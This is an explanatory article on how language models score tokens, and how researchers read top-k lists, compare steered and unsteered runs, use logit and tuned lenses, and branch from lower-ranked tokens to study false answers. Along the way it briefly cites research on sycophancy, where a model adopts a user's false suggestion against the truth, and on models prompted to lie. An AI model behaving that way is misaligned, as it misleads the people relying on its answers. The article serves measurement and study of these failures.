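# Correct answers among a language model's top-ranked tokens when it gives a false answer

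## How a language model scores and picks its next token

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, called a token, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the network scores the whole vocabulary again. Readers normally see only the picked tokens, but software can also list the highest-scoring tokens at each step. When a model answers a factual question wrongly, this list shows which other answers scored highly, and sometimes the correct answer is among them.

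A model that ranks the right city second and a model that ranks it forty-thousandth can write the same false sentence. The ranks alone don't establish that the right answer was available in the first model and absent from the second. Whether that follows depends on how the models produce their scores and on what exactly one claims after finding the correct answer near the top.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

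A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig*, a reference page for developers, gives its length as about four characters. Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer words take several. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives a vocabulary size of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens.

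A token's raw score is called its logit. To compute the logits, the network first processes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers in those layers are its activations, and the last of them form a vector *h*, a list of a few thousand numbers that summarises the context. Each token *v* in the vocabulary has a vector *u* of the same length. The logit of *v* is the inner product of *h* and *u*, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability.

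A function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here *z* with subscript *v* is the logit of token *v*, the sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, and lower ones shift probability toward the tokens with the highest logits.

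Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. A logit of 6.0 is therefore meaningless on its own, and only the differences between logits at the same step matter. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp(*d*/*T*), where *d* is the difference between their logits.

A token's rank is its position when all tokens are ordered by logit, with 1 for the highest. The rank is the same at every temperature, because dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. The top-k list contains the *k* tokens with the highest logits at one step, in order of rank.

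### An invented example

Suppose a model has to continue the words "The capital of Washington state is". The correct answer is Olympia, but Seattle is a natural mistake because it is the state's largest city. The logits below are invented, and the example assumes that each city name is a single token and that the temperature is 1.

| Rank | Token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
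|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seattle | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Olympia | 5.2 | 181.3 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Tacoma | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Spokane | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.04 |
| 5 | the | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.01 |

The five exponentials add up to about 649.7, and all other tokens have logits so low that they add almost nothing to this total. Dividing each exponential by the total gives the last column.

The logit difference between the correct token and the false one is 5.2 minus 6.0, or −0.8, so Seattle is about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as probable as Olympia. Someone without access to the logits can often get the same difference from log probabilities, which several commercial services return. Dong (2025) explains in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that a log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, so it is 0 for a certain token and negative for any other. Seattle's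 is −0.48 and Olympia's is −1.28, again 0.8 apart. At temperature 1 the two methods always give the same difference, because a log probability is the logit minus a constant that all tokens at that step share.

Nothing in the calculation refers to the actual capital of Washington. Training fits the model's probabilities to a large body of text, and in Aboulalaâ's formulation a high probability means that a continuation is typical, not necessarily that it is correct. Typical continuations are often correct, since people mostly write true sentences about state capitals. But a city that appears in many sentences about Washington could score high here even if it is not the capital.

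### Rules for choosing a token

Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token. In the example, it picks "Seattle" every time, so the model gives a false answer even though the correct one is ranked second.

Greedy decoding considers only one step at a time. Its choices are therefore only locally optimal, and it can miss a very probable token that comes after a less probable one (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Tokens*). The probability of a stretch of text is the product of the probabilities at each step. If, again using invented numbers, many continuations are possible after "Seattle" and the most probable has a probability of 0.3, the best two-token text starting with "Seattle" has a probability of 0.62 × 0.3, or about 0.19. If a full stop after "Olympia" has a probability of 0.9, "Olympia" with a full stop has a probability of 0.28 × 0.9, or about 0.25. Greedy decoding still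 picks "Seattle", although the most probable two-token text starts with "Olympia".

The alternative to greedy decoding is sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, with each piece's length proportional to its token's probability. In the example, the dart lands on Olympia about 28 times in 100 and on Tacoma about 5 times. Sampling can therefore produce a false answer even when the false token does not have rank 1. If the logits of Seattle and Olympia were swapped, Olympia would have rank 1, but the model would still name another city in more than a third of its attempts.

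Sampling from the whole vocabulary can produce an occasional absurd word in a long text, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens each have a tiny chance of being picked, and those chances add up. Two common rules exclude these tokens.

Top-k sampling keeps the *k* highest-ranked tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the next token from them. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), an early source for the method, drew each word of a story from the 10 most likely candidates. With *k* = 2 in the Washington example, only Seattle and Olympia remain, and their probabilities rise to 0.69 and 0.31.

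*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. The user sets a threshold *p* between 0 and 1, and the rule keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.8, it keeps Seattle and Olympia, because Seattle has a probability of only 0.62 and the two together reach 0.90. With *p* = 0.95, it also keeps Tacoma. With *p* = 0.6, it keeps only Seattle, which gives the same result as greedy decoding.

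The argument for top-p sampling is that no single *k* suits every context. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, and a *k* of 40 would include 39 poor candidates. At the start of a story, hundreds of words would do, and the same *k* would exclude most of them. Top-p sampling sets a threshold on total probability instead, so the number of candidates varies with the context.

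The softmax formula is undefined at a temperature of exactly zero because it divides by the temperature. Software usually gives that setting a meaning by convention. vLLM, a library for running language models, uses greedy decoding.

A top-k list shows the k most probable tokens at a position, while top-k sampling restricts the model's choice to the k most probable tokens and so affects what it writes. The two can use different values of k. One can read a list of 20 tokens while the model decodes greedily, or read only the top 5 while it samples from 40. Google Cloud has a separate setting for each: "topK" limits the tokens from which the model may choose, and "logprobs" sets how many of the most probable tokens the service returns at each position. vLLM also separates the two settings, and it always returns the log probability of the chosen token because a sampled token may lie outside the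 list.

In the Washington example, setting *p* to 0.6 prevents Olympia from appearing in the text, even though it still ranks second in the model's scores.

### Three claims about the correct token

Someone who finds Olympia at rank 2 might say that the correct token is in the list, that it ranks above comparable wrong answers, or that the model would have continued from it to a correct answer. People often conflate these claims, perhaps because all three seem true of a list like the one above, but some can be true while others are false.

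Whether the correct token is in the list depends on *k*. Olympia is absent at *k* = 1 and present at *k* = 2. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every correct token is present at *k* = 50,000, so its presence there is uninformative. Any count based on presence is therefore meaningless without its *k*, including Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer counts as present in the top-k list.

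Claiming that the correct token ranks above comparable wrong answers requires deciding which answers are comparable. Tacoma and Spokane are comparable to Olympia because they are cities in the same state and fit the sentence just as well. Olympia ranks above both and below Seattle. If Olympia's invented logit were 3.0 instead of 5.2 and the others stayed the same, Tacoma and Spokane would move up to ranks 2 and 3, and Olympia would drop to rank 4, still in the top 5. But a model might produce this order if it connected the sentence with Washington's cities in general and had nothing that marked out the capital. Olympia's presence in the list would then reflect little more than the topic of the question.

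Comparing the correct answer with "the" or an unrelated word would not help much, since almost any city in Washington outranks a random noun. Even a lead over Tacoma and Spokane is weak evidence in a single case, because one name may be more common in the training text. The comparison is more convincing when correct answers outrank plausible wrong answers over many questions.

The claim that the model would complete the token into a correct answer is a prediction about text it has not yet generated. A researcher can test this by adding "Olympia" to the sentence and letting the model continue. The model may stop there, which gives the right answer, or it may write "Olympia's larger neighbour, Seattle", which starts with the correct token but gives the false answer. Names that take several tokens are harder to judge, because a first piece such as "Olymp" could lead to "Olympia" or "Olympic".

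A token that does not look correct can also begin a correct answer. The token "the" at rank 5 names no city, so nobody scanning the list for the capital would count it as correct, but the model might continue it as "the city of Olympia". The only way to find out is to generate the rest of the answer.

### Situations in which a model gives a false answer

The same five lines could come from models in quite different situations, and the list alone does not reveal which of them applies.

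- The model may never have learned the fact, which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call an encoding failure.
- It may have a recall failure, in the same authors' terms, which means that it can complete the fact in the passage where the fact originally appeared but cannot give it reliably when someone asks.
- A user or a prompt may suggest a different answer, and a model that agrees with the user's stated view, against the answer it gives when no view is stated, shows sycophancy, which a definition quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes as putting the user's beliefs before the truth.
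- The prompt may tell the model to lie, as in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), where the questions are as simple as the name of Australia's capital.
- Someone may alter the model's activations while it runs, for instance by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes the model's behaviour, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, use the term activation steering for this kind of intervention.

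## Recording and comparing the top-k list at one decoding step

A single list can't distinguish these situations, but a second list, recorded from the same model without the suspected cause, can help. If Olympia ranks first when nobody has mentioned Seattle, and second after a user has suggested Seattle, the suggestion probably caused the drop. This holds only if nothing else differs between the two runs, and most of the work in recording these lists is ensuring that nothing else does.

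Steering toward error means making a false answer more likely, whether through a user's suggestion, an instruction to lie or a change to the model's activations. The unsteered run leaves out that influence.

### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt and every token of the reply that comes before the answer. This includes text that users don't normally see, such as the system message and the markers that chat software puts around each turn. Spaces count as well.
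2. Find the first answer token, which is the first token at which the correct and the false answer differ. To do this, split both answers with the model's own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and go along them until they part.
3. Run the model on the text up to that point and save the logits for the next token, before any temperature or top-p setting acts on them.
4. Sort the tokens by logit and write down the top *k* with their ranks, logits and probabilities. Save the logits of the correct and the false token separately, in case either is outside the list.
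5. Mark the correct token, the false token and a few control tokens, which are plausible wrong answers that the steering does not promote. It is safer to choose the controls before looking at the steered list.
6. Turn the steering on, change nothing else, and record the list again at the same position.
7. Compare the two lists using differences between tokens, never the logit of one token alone.

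Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used a version of this procedure on 13 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at various stages of training. They gave each checkpoint the same multiple-choice questions with and without an extra first line, such as "I think the answer is B", and kept the rest of the prompt identical. Every prompt ended in "Answer:", and they read the logits of the option letters immediately after it. For chat models, they put "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, so the model could not write an introduction first.

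Without a fixed opening, the unsteered model might begin with "The capital is" and the steered model with "You're right, it's". The lists of next tokens could then differ only because the preceding wording differs. Giving both models the same opening avoids this problem, but one of them may never have produced that opening on its own.

Identical runs can also give slightly different numbers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's chat API, warns that repeated requests may return different results even with the same random seed. Recording the unsteered list several times shows how much the numbers vary without steering. If a logit difference varies by 0.2 across those runs, a change of 0.1 under steering is not evidence that the steering had an effect.

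### Comparing the two lists

Take the list in the Washington example as the steered run. The table sets it beside an unsteered run, whose logits are also invented.

| Token | Unsteered logit | Unsteered probability | Unsteered rank | Steered logit | Steered probability | Steered rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 6.0 | 0.76 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Seattle | 4.0 | 0.10 | 2 | 6.0 | 0.62 | 1 |
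| Tacoma | 3.6 | 0.07 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Spokane | 3.3 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 4 |
| the | 2.0 | 0.01 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 5 |

Olympia's rank goes from 1 to 2. Rank is easy to understand but coarse, since the token at rank 2 may be almost as probable as the top token or a million times less probable. Olympia's probability falls from 0.76 to 0.28, which gives a better idea of how often sampling would pick it. But a token's probability depends on every other token's logit, so the fall does not show how Olympia's own logit changed.

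The logit difference between the correct and the false token goes from 6.0 − 4.0 = +2.0 to −0.8, a change of 2.8. The log-odds of the two tokens are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and at temperature 1 they equal the logit difference:

$$\ln\frac{p(c)}{p(f)} = z_c - z_f$$

Here *c* is the correct token and *f* is the false one. Olympia is about 7.4 times as probable as Seattle in the unsteered run and about 0.45 times as probable in the steered run, so the odds fall by a factor of 16.

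A single logit is not enough for this comparison, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the steering had also raised every logit by 3, Olympia's logit would have risen from 6.0 to 8.2, and someone who looked only at that logit would conclude that the steering had favoured the correct answer. The fall from 6.0 to 5.2 in the table is just as uninformative by itself.

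The change of 2.8 could come from Olympia falling or Seattle rising, and a control token can help separate the two. Measured against Tacoma, Olympia's lead falls by 0.7, from 2.4 to 1.7, while Seattle's rises by 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.5. The steering mostly raised Seattle and did much less to suppress Olympia. If Olympia had lost 0.7 and Seattle had gained nothing, Olympia would have kept rank 1 with a probability of about 0.61. Seattle's gain alone would have put Seattle first by 0.1.

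Spokane gives the same two numbers as Tacoma. With "the" as the control, Olympia loses 0.8 and Seattle gains 2.0. Measured by change in log probability, Olympia loses 1.0 and Seattle gains 1.8, which exaggerates Olympia's loss because Seattle's rise takes probability from every other token. No control provides an absolute zero, so a token is "overtaken" or "suppressed" only relative to some reference. If the steering had pushed up every city except Olympia, Tacoma would be a poor control, because Olympia would seem to fall even though it hadn't fallen relative to words that aren't cities. Using several controls and reporting how much their results differ is a reasonable protection against this.

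Whether the top token changes depends on both its original lead and the steering. Yao and colleagues measure the steering separately by subtracting the model's lead with the suggestion from its lead without it, and call the difference the push. In the Washington example, the push is 2.8, more than Olympia's original lead of 2.0, so Seattle takes rank 1. If Olympia's original lead had been 3.5, it would still be 0.7 ahead after the same push. A model that changes fewer answers may therefore be just as easy to influence but have started with larger leads. To account for this, Yao and colleagues divided the questions into five equal groups by the size of the lead and compared suggestions within each group.

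Other studies apply the same formula to different tokens. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, take the logit of the answer the model chooses under a neutral prompt and subtract the logit of the answer it chooses under a biased one. A positive difference means that the model leans toward the answer it chose under the neutral prompt, which may itself be wrong.

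### Choosing the right token and position

Correct and false answers can start with the same token. If the correct answer is "New Jersey" and the false one is "New York", "New" may top the list at the start of the answer whichever state follows. The useful list is the one at the next step, when "New" is already in the preceding text of both runs. The same applies to years if the model's tokenizer splits "1912" and "1915" into "19" and the last two digits.

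Spelling and spacing cause the opposite problem, because they spread one answer over several tokens. "Olympia" with a space before it is usually a different token from "Olympia" without one, and each has its own logit. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user who had asked the model to score a text from 1 to 10 posted a list with separate entries for "8", " eight", " Eight", the German " acht" and the Spanish " ocho".

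Adding up the probabilities of all the variants gives the probability of the answer. In terms of logits, the combined score of a set *S* of variants is

$$z_S = \ln \sum_{v \in S} \exp(z_v)$$

If a second spelling of Olympia had a logit of 4.2 in the steered run, the two spellings would have a combined logit of 5.5 and trail Seattle by 0.5 instead of 0.8. The false answer's spellings need to be combined too, or the comparison will be biased toward the correct answer. A strict answer format makes most of this combining unnecessary. Someone who replied in the thread required GPT-4o to output either "yes" or "no" in a fixed pattern, and "yes" received 32.1% of the probability and "no" 67.9%. The variants "Yes" and " no" (with a leading space) together received less than 0.001%.

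More seriously, the original poster's list cannot be the true top of a next-token distribution. It put "7" first with a probability of about 0.000000015 and "8" far below it, although the model almost always wrote 8. Probabilities over the whole vocabulary add up to 1, so even with 250,000 tokens the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1 in 250,000, or 0.000004. The person replying suspected that the poster had looked at the wrong position, perhaps missing a token for the space before the number. The same person found that reformatting the instruction moved the answer one token later, so a script that always reads, say, the fourth token would record a different token without any warning.

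### Replies that open with "Sure"

A chat model may write "Sure, the answer is" before answering, or it may refuse. In either case, the first token of the reply is not the first answer token, and the scores of possible answers at that position may be only weakly related to what the model goes on to write.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this matters. They tested six chat models on 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, showing each question ten times with the options in different orders. One method took the option letter with the highest log probability at the first token of the reply. The other used a separate classifier, 99% accurate in their tests, to identify the option chosen in the model's written reply. The methods disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3% for the largest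 (70 billion).

Refusals explained part of the disagreement, but a considerable share remained. The two methods also disagreed on questions that didn't ask for opinions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, they disagreed on 51.4% of answers from the smallest Llama 2 model and on 9.0% to 15.1% of answers from three models made by the company Mistral. The Llama model scored 41.0% when Wang and colleagues graded its written replies and 34.9% when they graded its first tokens. Someone relying on first tokens would have counted false answers that the model didn't give in its written replies. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally scored better on MMLU.

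Asking the models to start their replies with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six, but didn't remove it. Giving an example could increase it. When the prompt contained a sample ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. The answers in its written replies were spread more evenly across the options.

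In more recent tests with a tightly controlled format, first-token readings agree with the written answer much more often. Yao and colleagues read the letter logits and then let the model continue greedily from the same position. Whichever checkpoint, format or dataset they used, the model wrote the highest-scoring letter at least 98.5% of the time, apart from two cases. The base version of Mistral (before any chat training) wrote no letter on up to a tenth of rows in the sets with four options, and the base version of Qwen2.5 did the same on one dataset. Both the models and the format differ from the 2024 study, so the improvement can't be attributed to newer models alone. Starting the reply with "Answer:" gives the model much less opportunity to open with "Sure". A simple safeguard is to let the model finish its reply on every question and report how often the text agrees with the list.

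### Lettered options

When a multiple-choice prompt calls for one letter from A to D, those four letters tend to be at the top of the list. The correct letter is then in the top 4 because of the format, even if the model's scores carry no information about the question. If the four letters filled the top four ranks in random order, the correct one would be in the top 2 half the time and in the top 3 three quarters of the time. A finding that the correct letter ranked second after a false answer should be compared with those figures.

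The two remaining wrong letters can serve as controls, but models also favour particular letters, as the run of Cs shows. Yao and colleagues rotated the options so that the correct answer fell on each letter equally often. They also calculated probabilities over the option letters alone, which suits their question but hides how probable the letters were in the full vocabulary. If "Sure" had a probability of 0.9 and the four letters shared 0.02, the leading letter could still have 0.6 after rescaling. The letters' combined probability in the full vocabulary is therefore worth saving.

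When a suggestion names an option, part of its effect may come from the letter's appearance in the prompt. Yao and colleagues therefore included a line that mentions an option without recommending it: "One of the listed options is B." Any additional effect of a user's claim comes from recommending the option. In the Washington example, a neutral remark that mentions Seattle could similarly replace the suggestion that Seattle is the capital.

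### What providers return in late 2026

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the network, so anyone with sufficient hardware can run the models and save all the logits. Companies that offer a model only through an API, an interface for programs, return at most a few log probabilities.

OpenAI lets developers request up to 20 tokens at each position but warns that it may return fewer. Its guide to its newest models, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before its visible answer, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they return no lists.

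The API does not always work as documented, though. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested earlier models with reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more top tokens ended in server errors. A later request for 20 top tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which both returned lists in the other thread, are scheduled to be shut down on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat experiments on them through OpenAI.

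The ranking in a list recorded with a model's reasoning off may be different with reasoning on. Even a complete list from a reasoning model would be hard to compare between runs, because the reasoning comes before the answer and will usually differ once the steering is on. The model may also have written the answer in its reasoning before it reaches the first answer token, leaving almost no probability for anything else. With open models, researchers can take measurements during the reasoning. Feng and colleagues divided the written reasoning into ten equal parts and measured the logit difference at each point.

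Dong explains that Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, returns the chosen token and the top alternatives. LangChain, a software library that connects to it, lists the permitted number of candidates as 1 to 20. Dong's guide dates from July 2025, so support on later Gemini models needs testing. In a report on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a user says a newer interface lacks the necessary settings.

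Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface, but Anthropic's 2025 compatibility table lists the log-probability setting as ignored. According to the 2026 edition of that page, Anthropic drops most unsupported settings without an error message. A script could therefore collect thousands of normal-looking replies before anyone noticed that the top-k lists were missing.

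### Tokens outside the returned list

An incomplete list still limits how probable the missing tokens can be. If a service returns the *k* most probable tokens, with probabilities from *p* with subscript 1 down to *p* with subscript *k*, any other token *v* satisfies

$$p(v) \le \min\left(p_k,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\right)$$

A missing token can't be more probable than the last one returned, and its probability can't exceed what is left after summing the list. Suppose a service returned only Olympia and Seattle from the unsteered run. Their probabilities sum to about 0.87, which leaves 0.13, but no missing token can exceed Seattle's 0.10. If the service also returned Tacoma, at 0.069, only 0.065 would remain, and that would become the limit. Since 0.065 is about a twelfth of Olympia's 0.76, every missing token's logit would then be at least 2.4 below Olympia's.

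These are only upper limits, and a correct token missing from a list of 20 could have rank 21 or rank 40,000. OpenAI reports the log probability of a token outside the top 20 as −9999.0, a placeholder that would badly distort an average even if it appeared only once. Rounding can also make the remaining probability useless as a limit. In the forum thread about GPT-4.1, several tokens had a log probability of exactly 0.0, meaning a probability of 1, while their alternatives still had small positive probabilities. In such cases, the probability of the last returned token is the usable limit.

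### Readings from earlier layers

With an open model, a researcher can also ask which tokens would score highly before the network has finished its calculation. Each layer adds an update to the vector that it receives from the layer before, so the vector keeps the same length throughout. The logit lens applies the output layer to one of these intermediate vectors, as though all later updates were zero:

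$$z_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell) \cdot u_v$$

Here *h* with subscript ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, *u* with subscript *v* is the output vector of token *v*, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the network applies before its output layer. This gives a top-k list for every layer. If Olympia ranked above Seattle halfway through a steered run but below it near the end, these lists could show the change.

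The output layer is trained to decode only the final vector. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the internal representation drifts from layer to layer, so the output layer can decode earlier vectors incorrectly. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the last input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased towards some tokens. Averaged over a large body of text, its probabilities differed from the model's final ones by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

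They proposed the tuned lens as a correction. It passes the intermediate vector through a learned transformation, made up of a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer, and then applies the logit lens:

$$z_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) \cdot u_v$$

Training adjusts *A* and *b* to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, without changing the model. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better throughout.

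The two lenses are most likely to disagree at early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the logit lens's top token at these layers was usually not one of the thousand most frequent tokens. This is probably because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that thousand, so an inaccurate reading often produces one of them. A small city's name at the top of an early list could be the result of such a reading. The tuned lens put frequent tokens at the top, and further checks in the same study indicated that training the lens had not created this pattern.

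The choice of lens may matter little for some comparisons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign that the choice significantly affected its results, although the check used a single random seed and few layers. Rescaling the scores can distort a comparison more. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set the lowest score among four option letters to 0 and the highest to 1 at every layer, so a lead of 0.1 and a lead of 10 can look the same in their graphs.

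The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, whether or not that output is true. If Seattle ranks first at an early layer, the vector there may contain little about Seattle except clues that let the lens predict the model's answer. Belrose and colleagues found that lenses trained on one model worked well on a version with further training, but a steering vector changes the activations directly and may produce vectors unlike any the lens was trained on. Before comparing steered and unsteered runs layer by layer, a researcher should check that the lens's predictions still approach the model's real output in the last few layers of both.

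## Following lower-ranked tokens to complete answers

A list with Olympia at rank 2 shows how highly the model scored that token, but not what the model would write after it. A researcher can find out by selecting that token and letting the model finish the answer. Doing this for several tokens in the same list is called branching.

The test is needed because many false answers start with a correct token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined false answers to factual questions in which the possible first tokens of the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In about 80% of these answers, the model's top token was one of those first tokens, and the answer went wrong later. One model that should have answered "Adam Smith" wrote "Adam Levine". Some of the accepted first tokens are very short, such as "C" for one name of Saint Basil's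 Cathedral, and could begin thousands of other answers.

### The branching procedure

1. Fix the prompt and all text before the first answer token, and record the top-k list at that point.
2. Add the top token to the text and let the model continue greedily until it ends its answer or reaches a length limit.
3. Return to the same point and do this for each of the other *k* − 1 tokens.
4. Force some comparable wrong tokens as a control, and let the model continue from those as well.
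5. Grade all the finished answers without telling the grader which token each one started from.
6. Report the rank of every token that led to a correct answer, along with the answers from the other branches.

Branching generates *k* continuations instead of one. With *k* = 20 and a limit of 50 tokens, the model generates at most 1,000 tokens per question. Branching again at the next step would produce 400 continuations. All branches share the text before the fork, so the software can process it once and store the result. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that short branches therefore take little time and memory.

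The grader can make mistakes. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the grader and compared 200 of its verdicts with labels that one of the researchers had checked. The verdicts matched the labels in 93% of cases. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the grader had rejected a correct answer, for instance because the answer gave only the year instead of the full date.

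Greedy continuation also follows only one path from each token. If that path ends in a false answer, sampling other continuations from the same token might still produce a correct one.

Finding a correct branch can also be misleading, because someone who already knows the answer picks the branch. On a yes-or-no question, a few branches will usually include both answers, so one will be correct. Even on open questions, a correct answer among *k* branches doesn't mean the model could have selected it.

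Sok and colleagues branched on every token in the smallest set that held 95% of the probability. In 43% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors, one of these tokens could begin the reference answer, and at least one branch reached a correct answer in 63.0% of those errors. In the other 57%, no token in the set could begin the reference answer, yet a branch still reached a correct answer in 24.8% of cases. Some of those branches probably gave another accepted name, or put a word such as "the" before the answer. Checking the sets only for tokens that could begin the reference answer would have missed these correct answers.

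### Tokens that resemble the top token

Peng, An and Shang (2025), in *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*, tested how well a first token's rank predicts whether the completed answer is correct. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 requests with many possible answers, such as naming some computer scientists, and had it continue greedily from each of the 100 highest-ranked first tokens. GPT-4o judged the answers with about 95% accuracy.

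The highest ranks mostly led to correct answers, but the middle ranks contained many tokens that merely resembled the top ones. Tokens with similar output vectors get similar logits in every context. When the model was asked for black and white animals, "P" ranked first and led to "Panda". Other capital letters also ranked high, including "Q", which led to "Quokka", a brown animal. "Sk", the start of "Skunk", was at rank 43.

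To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 1,024 clusters of tokens with similar vectors and looked at the tokens ranked 11 to 100. Averaged over 12 categories of request, tokens from the same cluster as one of the top ten led to a correct answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the rest, although the rest ranked lower on average in every category.

These success rates would be much lower for questions with a single correct answer. But the resemblance effect comes from the way models compute logits, so it should also apply to those questions. A single letter may be at rank 15 because it resembles a different letter at rank 1.

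### Comparable wrong tokens as a control

A forced token can reveal part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact, and a model may do the same.

Sok and colleagues forced the first token of the reference answer in 16 open models on three sets of English questions. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's errors. They also grouped errors by the rank that the model had given the correct token, and averaged the results over the 16 models:

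| Rank of the correct first token | Corrected by forcing the token | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6 to 50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

The model has already chosen the rank 1 token, so there is nothing to force. The rank 1 row is smaller than Yeom and colleagues' results would suggest, probably in part because they accepted the first token of any alternative name, while Sok and colleagues used one reference answer.

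Below rank 1, the model completes an answer correctly more often when it starts from a token it ranked higher. But forcing the correct token also corrected 30.3% of errors in which that token ranked below the top thousand. Those answers don't seem nearly available, and the information in the forced token may explain many of the corrections.

Forcing a random token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average, so forcing a token doesn't by itself help. In two Llama models, forcing the most probable wrong token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. This second control is weaker than it looks, because when the model was already going to answer wrongly, its most probable wrong token is usually the one it would have chosen anyway, and forcing it changes nothing.

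A better control swaps tokens between questions. Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about people, and forced the first token of each correct answer on both questions, so every token was right for one question and wrong for the other. They used only questions where the correct token was outside the 95% set, and compared cases where the model gave the two tokens probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other.

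The four models tested continued from both correct and wrong tokens. The correct token changed the model's original answer on 60% to 83% of questions, and the wrong token changed it on 63% to 89%. After a wrong token, the models' answers were mostly of the right type but almost never correct. A fluent completion is therefore weak evidence that the model connects the answer with the question.

The models tended to be more certain when they continued from the correct token than from a comparable wrong one. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was lower on average after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. For Llama-3.1 8B, choosing the continuation with lower entropy raised accuracy from 15.3% to 25.3%, compared with 30.1% when the model always received the correct token.

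### The probability of a whole answer

A branch also has a probability of its own. In the notation of *DoubtLess* (2026), the probability of a response *y* of *n* tokens to a prompt *x* is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and all earlier tokens of the response. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response, as in the Washington example.

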